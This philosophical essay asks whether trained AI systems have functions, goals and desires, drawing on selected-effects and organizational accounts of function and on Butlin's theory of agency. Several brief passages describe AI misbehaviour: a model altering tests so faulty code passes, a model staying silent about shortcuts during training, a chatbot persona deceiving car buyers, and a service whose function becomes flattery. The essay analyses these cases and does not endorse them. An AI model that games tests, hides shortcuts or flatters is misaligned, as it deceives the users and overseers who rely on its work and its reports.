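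SmartCredit's purpose could come from the engineers, who wanted to measure creditworthiness. It could come from the bank, which might later use the scores to choose who gets advertisements. Or it could come from training, which rewarded agreement with the assessors. If the assessors had always marked down people from one part of town, a network that does the same fails by the engineers' standard but does what training selected it to do. Lucie might reasonably care about both standards, because the bank has treated her unfairly by the engineers' standard, and the history of training explains why the network produced that score.

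Cappelen and Dever look outside a network, partly to its causal history, to explain what its outputs mean, but they think existing theories that do this are too closely modelled on human beings. They also propose a theory based on functions to explain how a system can apply a description, such as "high risk", to a person. Examining SmartCredit's roughly 150,000 connections on their own would not tell Lucie what her score means. But the network's training is also part of its history, so we can look outside the network without appealing to the engineers' intentions.

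### Functions and a good of one's own

The dairy cow's extra milk also suggests that a function may be a system's own only if performing it is good for the system. Most environmental ethicists would then exclude machines. According to *Consider the Xenobot*, they usually hold that artefacts aren't alive, have no interests and count as "mere things".

Many of the same philosophers think a tree has a good of its own, although it feels nothing, so they need to explain what makes drought bad for it. John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued in 2013 that the best explanation is natural selection. The function of a tree's roots is to take up water, because roots that did so helped earlier trees to survive and reproduce. The tree does badly when its parts can't do what selection favoured them for.

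But artefacts can have a history of selection too. People keep and copy the corkscrews that open bottles and abandon the designs that don't. Basl and Sandler concluded that if selection gives a mindless organism a good of its own, it also gives artefacts one, so rust could be bad for the corkscrew itself. They counted this against the view. This implication may be acceptable, since a corkscrew could have a good of its own without giving anyone a reason to protect it, and Basl has argued that people can ignore any such interests today's machines have.

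Parisa Moosavi, by contrast, finds it plausible that ordinary artefacts have no good of their own, and argues that intelligent machines are no different. She thinks machine learning makes a machine better at what it does but brings it no closer to having a good of its own. If she is right, and corkscrews have the kind of history that Basl and Sandler describe, then that kind of history can't be what gives a tree its good. Garson's example of an antibody whose function is to attack healthy tissue also suggests that a history of selection doesn't by itself make anything good for its bearer.

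Basl and Sandler's argument therefore counts against inferring that something has a good of its own because it has functions. The selected-effects account is unaffected, since it doesn't imply that functions are good for anyone. The argument also gives machines no claim to welfare. In Google's training run, the silence had a function that no person had chosen, but nothing suggests that the model benefited from it.

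## When does a trained system have goals and not only functions?

The model's silence about shortcuts had a function, but that doesn't mean the model had the goal of hiding anything, since a heart also has a function and has no goals. According to Butlin, a system gets goals by learning to do things because of what they lead to.

### Dretske's bird

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who described action as behaviour that thought controls. Dretske meant very little by "thought". A bird that pecks around a yard may find that red pellets taste good and come to seek them out. On Dretske's account, its pecking counts as action because the bird meets three conditions:

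1. It has an internal state that occurs when some feature of its surroundings is present. Here, a state of its visual system occurs when a red pellet is in view.
2. It learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, in this case to peck.
3. It learns this partly because the state and the feature go together. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would seldom have brought food, and the bird would not have formed the habit.

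Dretske held that the visual state then represents red pellets. In a minimal sense, the bird thinks there is a red pellet in front of it, and it pecks because it thinks so.

Dennett asked why the link has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One reply is that otherwise far too many things would count as agents. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant, changes the colour of its flowers in midsummer, so something inside it must track the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself. He suggests that an agent also needs some independence from what its designers knew, but he mostly grants Dretske's claim that the link must come from learning.

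His own complaint is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. As AlexNet trains, some pattern of activity inside it comes to occur when the picture shows a panda. The network learns to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. It learns this because the pattern goes with pandas, since otherwise the answer would have been wrong and training would have changed the weights. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be after anything. (Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, as Dretske had already discussed learning networks in a book of 1988.)

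AlexNet seems to have the function of labelling pictures correctly, but not the goal of doing so. It can get a picture right or wrong, much as a heart can pump well or badly. But its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't do one thing in order to be able to do another.

### The coin and the chest

Butlin therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to what he calls instrumental value. The learning must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and must promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction, such as a game.

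DQN's learning rule can meet this requirement. Suppose a player starts each game in a room with a coin and a door. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Going through the door earns nothing but leads to a second room, where the only possible action is opening a chest, which earns 10 points and ends the game. The estimated value of every action starts at 0. With a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, each update moves an action's estimate halfway towards the reward just earned plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the best next action.

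The first time the player goes through the door, the door's estimate stays at 0, because the chest's estimate is still 0. The player then opens the chest, and the chest's estimate rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. In the next game, the door leads to a chest with an estimate of 5, so the door's estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, although going through it has never earned a point. Taking the coin once gives the coin an estimate of only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the player now prefers the door.

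| Times tried | Chest | Door | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 0.875 |

With more games, the estimates approach 10, 9 and 1. A learner that counted only immediate reward would leave its estimate for the door at 0 and prefer the coin.

The player goes through the door because doing so has led to the chest. There is no comparable explanation of why AlexNet labels an image "panda". A single weight may have a function in choosing the door, but Butlin thinks explanations of this kind attribute goals to the whole system, because only the whole system interacts with its surroundings over an episode.

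This kind of learning doesn't require DQN's rule. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays many complete games, averages the total reward that followed each move, and then favours moves with higher averages. Another algorithm, R-Max, builds a table of what each action leads to and looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Butlin counts both as ways of becoming an agent. He excludes a system that only plans with a map its programmers supplied, because it hasn't learned. He generally also excludes a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change what the system faces next.

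The left-or-right learner that resembles an evolving population is a slot-machine player in this sense. There is a good case that it has selected functions, but on Butlin's account it has no goal.

His account is clearer about whether a system has a goal than about which goal it has. He describes the standard of success as greater reward over the episode. But in the two-room game, the high reward always comes with opening the chest, so the same history fits "open the chest" equally well as the standard.

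The learning rule doesn't refer to a body. Red pellets presumably taste good to the bird because it needs food, whereas DQN doesn't need points. On this account, needs help explain why some results reward an animal, but a system can have goals without them. Butlin sets aside theories of agency that focus on living things, such as Xabier Barandiaran's. Someone who thinks goals require needs will say that a high score isn't a success *for* DQN. Butlin can answer that the score is still the standard that explains why DQN plays as it does.

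### A frozen player, a copy and a text predictor

Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, after which it learns nothing. If an agent must be able to learn from the results of its actions, the system is then no longer an agent. Butlin instead considers how the system came to produce its outputs. A game-playing system that has stopped learning still goes through a door because doing so led to a chest during training, so on this view it is still an agent. By the same reasoning, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

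This seems right, since a person who can no longer form new memories can still try to make a cup of tea. If someone replaced the chest with a trap, the frozen player would walk into it in every game, but it would still be failing by the standard it acquired in training.

Suppose engineers record what the trained player does in each room and use supervised learning to train a second network on the record. The second network plays exactly as the first does, yet Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training was insensitive to what the moves led to. If the record had shown the player choosing the coin instead of the door, the copy would have learned to choose the coin just as readily. The door's advantages explain why the first network chose it, but they influenced the copy only through the record.

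That is a real difference between the two histories, but it is an awkward place to draw the line. Developers often train a small language model on the answers of a larger one. The small model could lack a goal that the large one has, even if both would behave identically in every situation. Butlin considers basing agency on what happens inside a system when it acts, which would avoid this result. He objects that such a theory would have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before producing an output. But DQN's outputs are estimates of future reward and AlexNet's are not, so the theory might be able to distinguish them. Butlin also accepts that a chance duplicate of an adult human, such as Davidson's Swampman, would not at first be an agent.

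Butlin's third case is a language model that has learned only to predict the next word. Preparing for later words would be useful when people use the model to write. But Butlin argues that its training could not have taught it to choose a word for the sake of later ones, because its predictions never affected the text it was given next.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues that seems to count against this. The researchers asked the chatbot Claude for a line to rhyme with one that ended in "grab it". An internal feature for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it then steered the choice of words towards a line ending in "rabbit". Claude had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that training on prediction alone produces such plans. Prediction alone might produce them,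 because human poets plan their rhymes and a good predictor has to anticipate where a line is heading. Butlin allowed for this possibility in 2022. A predictor that looks ahead only to guess the next word better is still not trying to influence what comes later.

### Language models that learn from long tasks

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argued that machines that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons. In 2024 he considered systems built on language models, and the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* set out his verdicts on four kinds of these systems.

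A chatbot without further training is a borderline case because it can pick up a pattern from its prompt but may not do so systematically enough. Chatbots trained on human ratings qualify as agents, with a reservation. Each word affects the later words of an answer, but the training deals with one prompt at a time, not whole conversations. Butlin also counted the 25 characters of Smallville, a simulated town, as agents. Software stores each character's goals and memories and repeatedly prompts a language model for the character's next action. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and organised it. The clearest case was Reflexion, a system in which the model evaluates each of its attempts and uses the result in the next.

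Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks, such as repairing a program. Each command the model issues changes what it sees next, and the reward may come only at the end, if the program passes its tests. Suppose the model succeeds 30 percent of the time when it edits the code straight away and 80 percent of the time when it first runs the program to see the error. If it tries each approach equally often, it succeeds 55 percent of the time. A training method that strengthens or weakens each attempt according to how far its reward is above or below the average will strengthen running the program first by 0.25 on average, and weaken editing straight away by the same amount. Since running the program doesn't itself repair anything, training strengthens that step only because it makes a later repair more likely to succeed.

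This is very close to Monte Carlo control, so on Butlin's account the resulting system has goals. Those goals may differ slightly from the ones its users have in mind. This kind of training covers many tasks and favours a general tendency to do whatever a request calls for, or at least whatever the tests check. A model that alters a test so that faulty code passes has not done what the user wanted, but it may still have met the standard used in training.

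A system can have goals in this sense without having desires. Butlin uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, whose inner state makes him turn on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so. It seems wrong to say that he has any reason to turn them on. Butlin proposes two further conditions for desire. The goal must feed into practical reasoning, a process that succeeds by its own standard when it finds actions that serve goals. The system must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. People do this when frustration leads them to give something up, or when they reflect on a desire and endorse it. The inhabitants of Smallville fail the second condition, because designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

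Butlin held that whether language models do practical reasoning depends on whether training has given them the function of responding to a stated goal with outputs that serve it. Rewarding models for completing tasks that users describe is a fairly direct way to produce that function, so the case that they have it has become stronger. Models also express preferences with some of the right structure. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that their ratings of the stages in simple two-step processes increasingly fit the pattern of valuing one state because it is likely to lead to another. The second condition remains a problem because a model that gets the goal of repairing a program from its prompt usually drops it when the task ends, and has little chance to weigh it against other goals over time.

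Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini think language agents probably have desires, because these agents meet the conditions set by most leading theories of mind. According to the slides, they and Butlin agree that characters like those in Smallville are agents that represent goals, but disagree about how much more a desire requires. Machines could therefore have goals even if they have no desires in Butlin's more demanding sense.

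### Do goals need a history?

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the yes-or-no question about agency with five scales: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. A system can score high on one and low on another. ChatGPT, as Dung describes it, starts only when someone sends a prompt and produces only text, so it lacks autonomy and efficacy. An agent that runs its own commands on a computer would score higher on efficacy, though it may still wait for a person to start it.

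A system with a goal in Dung's minimal sense tends towards certain states in many situations and maintains them despite disturbances, in a way that makes attributing the goal useful for predicting, understanding or controlling its behaviour. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, and chess programs qualify because "it wants to capture the queen" can be a useful prediction. Pocket calculators don't qualify, because saying that they want to get sums right doesn't help us predict anything new. Dung also thinks that sufficiently complex text predictors have the goal of predicting text accurately, but Butlin denies that they have any goals.

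A higher score requires the system to represent outcomes and their value separately from the actions that lead to them. Suppose that after the third round in the table, the chest in the two-room game begins to take away 10 points. A player that relies on stored estimates will open it three more times before it prefers the coin, because the loss lowers its estimate for the chest first and its estimate for the door only later. A player that represents both where the door leads and what the chest is worth can change course as soon as it learns of the change. Psychologists test animals similarly, by making a food less attractive and checking whether the animal still works for it. By this measure, DQN pursues its goals mostly out of habit.

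Dung holds that a system could in principle become an agent through evolution, design or some other route, so on his view the supervised copy has the same minimal goals as the player it imitates. This avoids the oddest result of Butlin's account. But like Butlin, Dung says that planning contributes to agency only if the system has learned which steps lead where, because he thinks planning should be flexible. If flexibility means being able to learn now, the frozen player's planning no longer contributes to its agency. If it means having learned in the past, whether planning contributes to agency still depends on the system's history.

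Dung uses needs only as an example. Enactivists, who think that goals arise from the way living things maintain themselves, persuaded him that every organism has minimal goals, but he doesn't require an artificial system to have anything to maintain.

Dung takes his minimal sense of "goal" from Dennett, and it is close to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise. It can also exclude the ball in the bowl, because gravity and the shape of the bowl already predict where the ball will go. (For things that aren't so simple, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a requirement to rule out puppets: the explanation of everything the system does must not run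 through someone else's beliefs and desires about what it does.)

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to what ChatGPT wants. They propose judging a set of beliefs and desires by its combination of accuracy, precision and ease of use (Berger and Dung, 2026, *Mask or Mind?*). They conclude that running copies of such models want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also want whatever the prompt tells them to pursue, as Beckmann and Butlin describe. A user who asks for help with a tax form can predict much of what the model will do by attributing these desires to it.

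An interpretationist treats the frozen player and its supervised copy alike because they behave alike. An interpretationist can also attribute a goal to an animal that fails to achieve it. A fox that digs in an empty burrow makes sense as an animal that wants a vole and is wrong about where it is. A system that nearly always fails is a harder case, because it is hard to attribute a goal that never helps to predict what happens. Butlin could still find a goal in that system's training. Bodily needs such as hunger help an interpretationist predict an animal's behaviour, but a program's behaviour may be just as predictable from the instructions in its prompt.

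Predictions of this kind work only if the attributed goals are coherent. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts such predictions with approaches that look for real internal representations, which don't by themselves require coherence. He argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent, which is close to what Butlin requires of desires.

### Two networks that catch blocks

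In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) looked for something that can't be learned from a creature's behaviour or history. Her simulated creatures each had at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between. They had to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. The creatures that did this best left the most offspring, which had random mutations. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced a creature that did the task perfectly.

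Six of the 13 perfect players had connections that ran in loops, so that some elements affected each other. In others, signals ran only one way, from sensors to motors. Albantakis compared one network of each kind using Φ (phi), a measure from integrated information theory. Roughly, Φ is how much less a system's present state determines about its past and future when the system is divided into parts, using the division that makes the least difference. In a one-way network, later elements never affect earlier ones, so some division makes no difference and Φ is 0. The two linked elements in the other network had a Φ above 0. Albantakis concluded that these two elements form an autonomous whole with a boundary of its own, while the one-way network is a cascade of switches that an observer chooses to treat as one thing.

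She thinks the integrated network is still a long way from having goals of its own, and that "it is trying to catch the small blocks" describes the rule the experimenter set. But she thinks a system must be a whole in this sense before a goal could mean anything to it. DQN's and AlexNet's networks both compute in one direction, so neither would be a whole on this test, although Butlin thinks that DQN, unlike AlexNet, is an agent.

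The two creatures catch and miss blocks in the same sense, so integration can't be what makes their behaviour succeed or fail, though it may be relevant to whether success matters to them. Another difficulty is that the autonomous whole Albantakis finds in the integrated network is only part of the system that plays the game. It consists of two elements and excludes the sensors and motors, which it needs to catch anything.

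Needs play no direct part here either. The creatures "survive" only in the sense that the program copies the high scorers, and nothing in them wears out. But Albantakis reports that a harder version of the task, which required more memory, favoured more integrated networks, and she argues that integration is an advantage where resources are scarce. Scarcity might therefore help to produce autonomous wholes without being part of what makes them autonomous.

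The creatures are also a problem for Butlin's account, because it requires learning and they learned nothing during their lives. It excludes them however closely selection tracked the results of their behaviour. It also seems to exclude a newly hatched sea turtle's crawl to the water, though most people would say that the turtle is trying to get there. Butlin accepts that his account still needs to be tested on animals, and when he first introduces it he refers to a history of "learning or selection". The broader wording seems better, because selection over whole lives can also favour a step for what it makes possible later.

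### What has the goal?

When a fox hunts a vole, the goal clearly belongs to the fox. It is harder to say what has the goal in a language model, because the same weights may run in thousands of conversations at once, and in each one the model plays a character, usually a helpful assistant. The goal could belong to the weights, to a running copy or to the character.

The weights are a poor candidate for the system that might have goals, because they do nothing by themselves and don't change during a conversation. Butlin specified in 2022 that by artificial agents he meant running implementations, not abstract algorithms. The hardware is a poor candidate too. Beckmann and Butlin note that one chip may handle many conversations in parallel, while a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas. They think the best of the familiar options is the model as it runs in one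 conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the system to the conversation's memory, so it can survive a switch to another model partway through.

Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model can't use the old model's stored internal states and has to reread the conversation to form its own. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the plan to end the line with "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might end it with "habit" instead. When the same model moves to another server, it usually rebuilds nearly the same states from the transcript, so the plan survives.

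This suggests that a goal that comes from a prompt, such as repairing a particular program, belongs to one running copy. The tendencies that training favoured are in the weights, so every copy has them, but they direct behaviour only when a copy is running. Two copies may therefore work against each other for different users even though they share everything they learned in training.

It is harder to tell whether a language model has goals when it may be playing a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model simulates characters and has no aims of its own. Berger and Dung repeat their example of a chatbot instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth. On this view, the dishonest salesman is a role, and the model no more intends to deceive the customer than an actor who plays the Joker intends to commit murder. But unlike an actor on stage, the chatbot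 might actually sell someone a car, and its outputs would be directed at the sale whether we attribute the goal to the model or to the character.

Recent experiments suggest that some characters have a firm basis inside the model. Researchers have found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery, and can change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, a single direction indicated how much the model favoured a task. When the model acted as the assistant, this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on a malicious character, the direction became strong for phishing, so the preference depended on the character and not on the weights alone.

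Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a model's character persists. They took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into presenting itself as a conscious being, and changed only the stored internal states from its earlier turns, not the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original states and a language model with the edited ones. So a running copy of the model maintains its character partly through its internal states, and the text alone doesn't determine that character. The result is preliminary and comes from a single model.

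*Fictionalism about Personas* argues that characters are fictions the model generates, in part because realists can't explain how training would give a character mental states. Butlin's account at least begins to explain how training could produce goals. If acting as a persistent problem-solver earns more reward over long tasks, training strengthens whatever makes the model act that way, and does so because of the behaviour's results. This doesn't show that the character has a mind, but it does give the behaviour a standard of success that doesn't depend on the fiction.

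A conversation can also push a model out of the assistant character and into a malicious one. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether a second mind has replaced the first or one mind has changed, as people usually say of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality altered after an iron rod went through his brain. Either way, the copy that was helping a user a few minutes earlier now directs its behaviour at something else, with the same weights and access to tools.

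## Does a part need a self-maintaining whole to have a function?

Selected functions and Butlin's goals both depend on a system's past, so an accidental duplicate of a trained chatbot would have neither. The organizational account avoids this dependence on the past by basing a part's function on what the part does now for a system that maintains itself. That makes it the natural choice for people who think a machine without needs can't have purposes.

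Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, give several reasons for explaining function by the present rather than by a history of selection. On the selected-effects account, a part's function makes no difference to what the part does now. The account also treats heart failure and mild short-sightedness simply as malfunctions, though the first kills and the second may do an animal very little harm. Christensen and Bickhard add that a mutation has to be useful before selection can favour it, so history can't be the original source of usefulness. A supporter of the selected-effects account can reply that selection only needs the mutation to cause more offspring, which doesn't yet set a standard that anything could fail to meet.

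### From a flame to a cell

Christensen and Bickhard call a system autonomous if it does work that creates the conditions for its own existence. A living cell does this by taking in energy and using it to repair itself, and cutting it at an arbitrary point usually kills it. A rock does nothing to maintain the bonds that hold it together, which formed when molten rock cooled, and breaking it leaves two smaller rocks.

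A candle flame also helps to keep itself going. Its heat vaporizes wax and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, call this circular dependence organizational closure. They think it gives even a flame a standard of sorts, since the flame must behave in certain ways or go out. But they deny that anything in the flame has a function, because all its chemical reactions feed a single structure, which then sustains them. On their account, a system with functions has to make distinct parts that do different jobs, and the flame makes no such parts, even though vaporizing wax and drawing in air might seem to be different jobs.

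A cell maintains itself. Its membrane keeps chemicals concentrated enough to react. Its DNA is a template for new proteins, which the cell constantly needs because the old ones break down quickly. Some of these proteins are enzymes, which control the reactions that produce the cell's other parts. Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, describe such parts as constraints, meaning that they control a flow of matter or energy, roughly as a pipe directs water. In a closure of constraints, each constraint depends on at least one other for its existence, and together they keep the system going. The cell is closed only in this sense, since it still needs food and energy from outside.

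A system need not be alive to have parts with functions, as a cell does and a flame does not. Mossio and colleagues imagine a molecule that only makes copies of itself. However complicated the molecule is, the copies all do the same thing, so none of them has a function. But suppose some copies start to produce a different molecule, which forms a membrane and keeps the raw materials close together. The copying molecules and the membrane then help to maintain the system in different ways, so both have functions.

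On this account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the organization of the system.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system is differentiated: it makes distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. It moves blood to the body's cells, the body builds and nourishes it, and other organs do other jobs. Oxygen is useful to the body but has no function, because the body doesn't make it and so it fails the second condition. A part can have a function without being vital. People can live without sight, but someone who can see relies on it to find food and get around, and would have to live differently without it.

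The account also counts as functions some effects that philosophers usually treat as accidents. Mossio and colleagues allow that a nose may have the secondary function of holding up spectacles, because in a society that makes spectacles this can help to maintain the wearer. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, which is part of a simpler way of staying alive.

### Five arrangements of the same network

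Mossio and colleagues leave open whether a non-living system could meet the conditions, though they say every known example is alive. How close a trained network comes to meeting them depends heavily on how people use it. In the first four rows of this table, the part is something inside the model, such as its induction head, and in the last row it is the model itself.

| Arrangement | Does the part help to maintain the whole? | Does the whole maintain the part? | Does the whole make distinct parts? | What is missing |
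|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored on a disk | No | No | No | A loop |
| Model answering questions with fixed weights | No | No | No | A loop |
| Model trained on its own text | Yes | Only through an outside program | In part | Its own means of repair |
| Agent that pays for its computing | Yes | Yes | Only if it builds its own | Perhaps the building of parts |
| Company and the model that funds it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

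A file of weights is like the rock. The file stays intact because the disk is stable, not because of anything the weights do. Putting the disk in a robot would give the system a body, but the induction head in the file would still do nothing to maintain that body. The file has no loop through which the head's effects could help preserve the head.

When the model runs, the induction head copies names, but good answers don't preserve the weights and bad answers don't damage them. The first two conditions are still unmet, as they would be for a talking robot that people charged and repaired. A chatbot stuck repeating a sentence comes slightly closer. Each repetition makes the next more likely, so the repetition sustains itself much as a flame does. But it is only one pattern, and it doesn't maintain the induction head that helps produce it.

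A real loop appears if developers keep training the model on its own writing, because the induction head then helps to produce the text that preserves it. In the earlier example, copying helped only if "Quill" followed "Tamsin" more than about one time in eight. If a model with the head chooses words according to its own probabilities, it will write "Quill" there about 40 percent of the time, so training on that text will tend to preserve the head. A model without the head would write "Quill" only 1 percent of the time, and training on its text would not favor creating one.

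The head also depends on the earlier part of the network that supplies its information about preceding words. If the head were gone and nothing else used that information, weight decay would slowly erase the earlier part. The two parts keep each other in existence, much as the heart and lungs do. But a separate training program measures the error and changes the weights, and the model does nothing to maintain that program. Christensen and Bickhard make a similar point about feedback in public-address systems, where the noise helps to sustain itself but depends almost entirely on the amplifier.

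The model probably fails the second condition, because its loop depends on a training program that it doesn't maintain. A defender of the model could call the training program part of its environment, since Mossio and colleagues say that self-maintenance doesn't require independence from the surroundings. But an organism uses food to repair itself, whereas the training program repairs the model.

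An agent that pays for the computers it runs on comes much closer. Suppose it earns 40 dollars a day repairing software for customers and spends 30 renting the computers. Without the part that finds bugs, it would earn only 20, and when its savings ran out, the hosting company would delete its files. The bug-finding part helps to pay for the computers, and the computers keep that part running, so the agent meets the first two conditions. The agent's payments determine whether electricity reaches its computers, even though money is neither matter nor energy.

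The third condition is harder to meet. The agent has distinct parts for finding customers, repairing code and paying bills, but its developers made them, and Mossio and colleagues require the system to generate its own parts. An agent that wrote its own tools, retrained its own weights and restored damaged files would have a good claim to meet this condition. It might still own no hardware and depend on technicians to replace broken disks, but a cow maintains itself even though it depends on microbes to digest grass. It matters more whether the agent's own activity secures the help. If a charity paid all the bills, the bug-finding part would no longer help to maintain the agent and would lose its function.

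A company that sells access to a model and spends the income on electricity, engineers and sales staff meets all three conditions. The model helps to keep the company going, the company built the model and keeps it running, and other departments contribute in other ways. Mossio and Saborido say that the account might extend to social organizations, and Christensen and Bickhard count cities as autonomous systems. The company includes people with bodily needs, but they can leave one by one while it carries on. Like the accounts department, the model doesn't need a body of its own to have a function.

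Mossio and colleagues suggest that artefacts may differ from organs because, once made, they don't depend on their makers for upkeep. A hammer survives if the firm that made it goes bankrupt. A model's weights might survive too, but the running service would stop if nobody paid for the electricity, so in this respect the service is more like an organ than a hammer. The service's function is whatever it does to keep the company going. If customers stay because the model flatters them, flattery is one of its functions, even if the engineers trained it for accuracy.

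### Organs that help someone else

Donkey semen clearly has a function, but it doesn't meet both conditions in any one animal. It does nothing to keep the donkey that produces it alive, so it fails the first condition in that donkey. It helps to produce a foal, but the foal didn't make it, so it fails the second condition in the foal. The philosopher Craig Delancey proposed separate definitions for functions within one generation and functions that extend into the next.

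Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, reply that one definition is enough. An animal replaces its materials and changes its shape throughout its life. It remains one self-maintaining system because each stage passes its organization to the next through a continuous material connection. Parent and offspring have such a connection too, because parts of the parent become parts of the offspring. Together they form a longer-lasting system, and reproduction is one of the ways it maintains itself.

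This reply doesn't extend easily to generations of models. Saborido and colleagues require that matter, not just form, pass from one generation to the next. When a company copies weights to a new computer, no piece of the old computer has to go with them. So by this standard, an old model and its successor would not form one self-maintaining system, even if the old model wrote all of its successor's training text. The company could still connect them, as a larger system that maintains each in turn.

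Artiga and Martínez argue in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* that the reply turns the account into a historical one. If the larger system is a line of donkeys, then semen has its function because earlier semen helped to produce the donkeys that make semen today, which is also how a historical theory explains its function. Hearts have helped to maintain the line too, so they see no good reason to treat the functions of hearts differently. They also point out that one donkey's semen helps to produce later semen, not itself. To get a true loop, one would have to count the semen of many generations as a single scattered object, which they find outlandish.

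Mossio and Saborido answer that closure is a mutual dependence between parts, not a sequence of past events. The heart keeps the lungs going, then the lungs keep the heart going, and then the heart keeps the lungs going again. To describe this as mutual dependence, a biologist has to ignore the times and treat the earlier and later heart as the same part. Mossio and Saborido propose treating semen in successive generations the same way. This does not require a long history, and they allow for a function that a part performs only once in the history of life.

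On the organizational account, unlike the selected-effects account, the self-funding agent's bug-finding part could have a function on its first day, before any selection had favoured it. The answer is less convincing for semen, because people already have good reason to think that a donkey has the same heart from one moment to the next, but not that its semen is the same as its father's.

Malfunction is also a problem for the organizational account. If a heart has a function only while it helps to maintain the body, a stopped heart has no function and so cannot malfunction. Mossio and colleagues answer that a part is dysfunctional relative to a class of systems, here animals whose way of staying alive requires a working heart. Artiga and Martínez object that the function of a stopped heart then no longer depends on what that heart does, which was the complaint about selected functions.

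Christensen and Bickhard start from the body's requirements instead. On their view, when the heart stops, the basic failure is that the cells don't get the blood they need. They leave aside the question of what it takes for a part to *have* a function, and accept that history may be relevant to it. Their approach works well for machines. If the self-funding agent's income no longer covers its costs, something has gone wrong for the agent, whichever part was supposed to prevent it.

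### Functions in the wrong places

Garson's main objection in 2017 was that the account is too liberal. Rider (2024) reports in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* that Garson thinks closure of constraints applies to many simple systems that nobody would call alive. The philosopher Michael Ruse had raised a similar problem with the water cycle. Rain fills rivers, rivers flow into the sea, and water evaporating from the sea forms the clouds that bring more rain, but clouds don't have the function of filling rivers. Mossio and colleagues reply that the cycle may maintain itself but is not differentiated. This is debatable, since clouds and rivers are distinct and move water in different ways.

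Rider argues that such counterexamples miss the point, because closure of constraints is better understood as the basis for a model than as a definition. A model often has to leave out detail to cover many cases, and the biologist Richard Levins held that no model can be as general, as realistic and as precise as possible at once. Rider therefore thinks the theory should be judged by how well it guides biologists' work. That may be the best way to use it in biology, but the theory could then show only whether modelling a machine this way is helpful, not whether the machine's parts really have functions. Rider's reading also fits poorly with the 2009 version, in which Mossio and colleagues say that a part has a function "if, and only if" it meets their conditions.

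Some artefacts seem to have functions they can't possibly perform. For example, people use feng shui mirrors to deflect an energy called qi, which no mirror can do. The philosopher Beth Preston concluded that these "phantom functions" refute the evolutionary theory of artefact functions. *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* argues that the theory can account for them. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, criticizes Preston's own criterion, on which phantom functions can be genuine. He argues that the criterion can't explain the features that make something a proper function, including the standard by which an artefact counts as failing.

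Holm is criticizing Preston, but phantom functions are also awkward for the organizational account. A mirror can't help to maintain anything by deflecting qi, though it might do so by reassuring its owner. Similarly, if a company sells a lie detector for chatbots that doesn't detect lies, and the sales keep the company in business, the detector's organizational function is to reassure customers. It may do this very well. We can say that it fails as a lie detector only by appealing to something else, such as what its designers intended or what its buyers wanted.

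### What the choice means for machines

Anyone who prefers the organizational account must accept that a machine's functions depend on its circumstances. If one copy of an agent pays its own bills and a charity supports another, their bug-finding parts may differ in function even though their weights and training are the same. On the selected-effects account, both parts have the same function. But the organizational account has no difficulty with accidental duplicates. Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat, and an untrained network that happened to match a chatbot could get one as soon as a company depended on it.

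The account also gives less support than it seems to for the view that machines can't have purposes. It implies that the parts of a stored model have no functions because the loop is missing, but people could supply one without building anything like a living body. A critic who relies on this account would have to check how people run a particular machine before concluding that nothing in it has a function.

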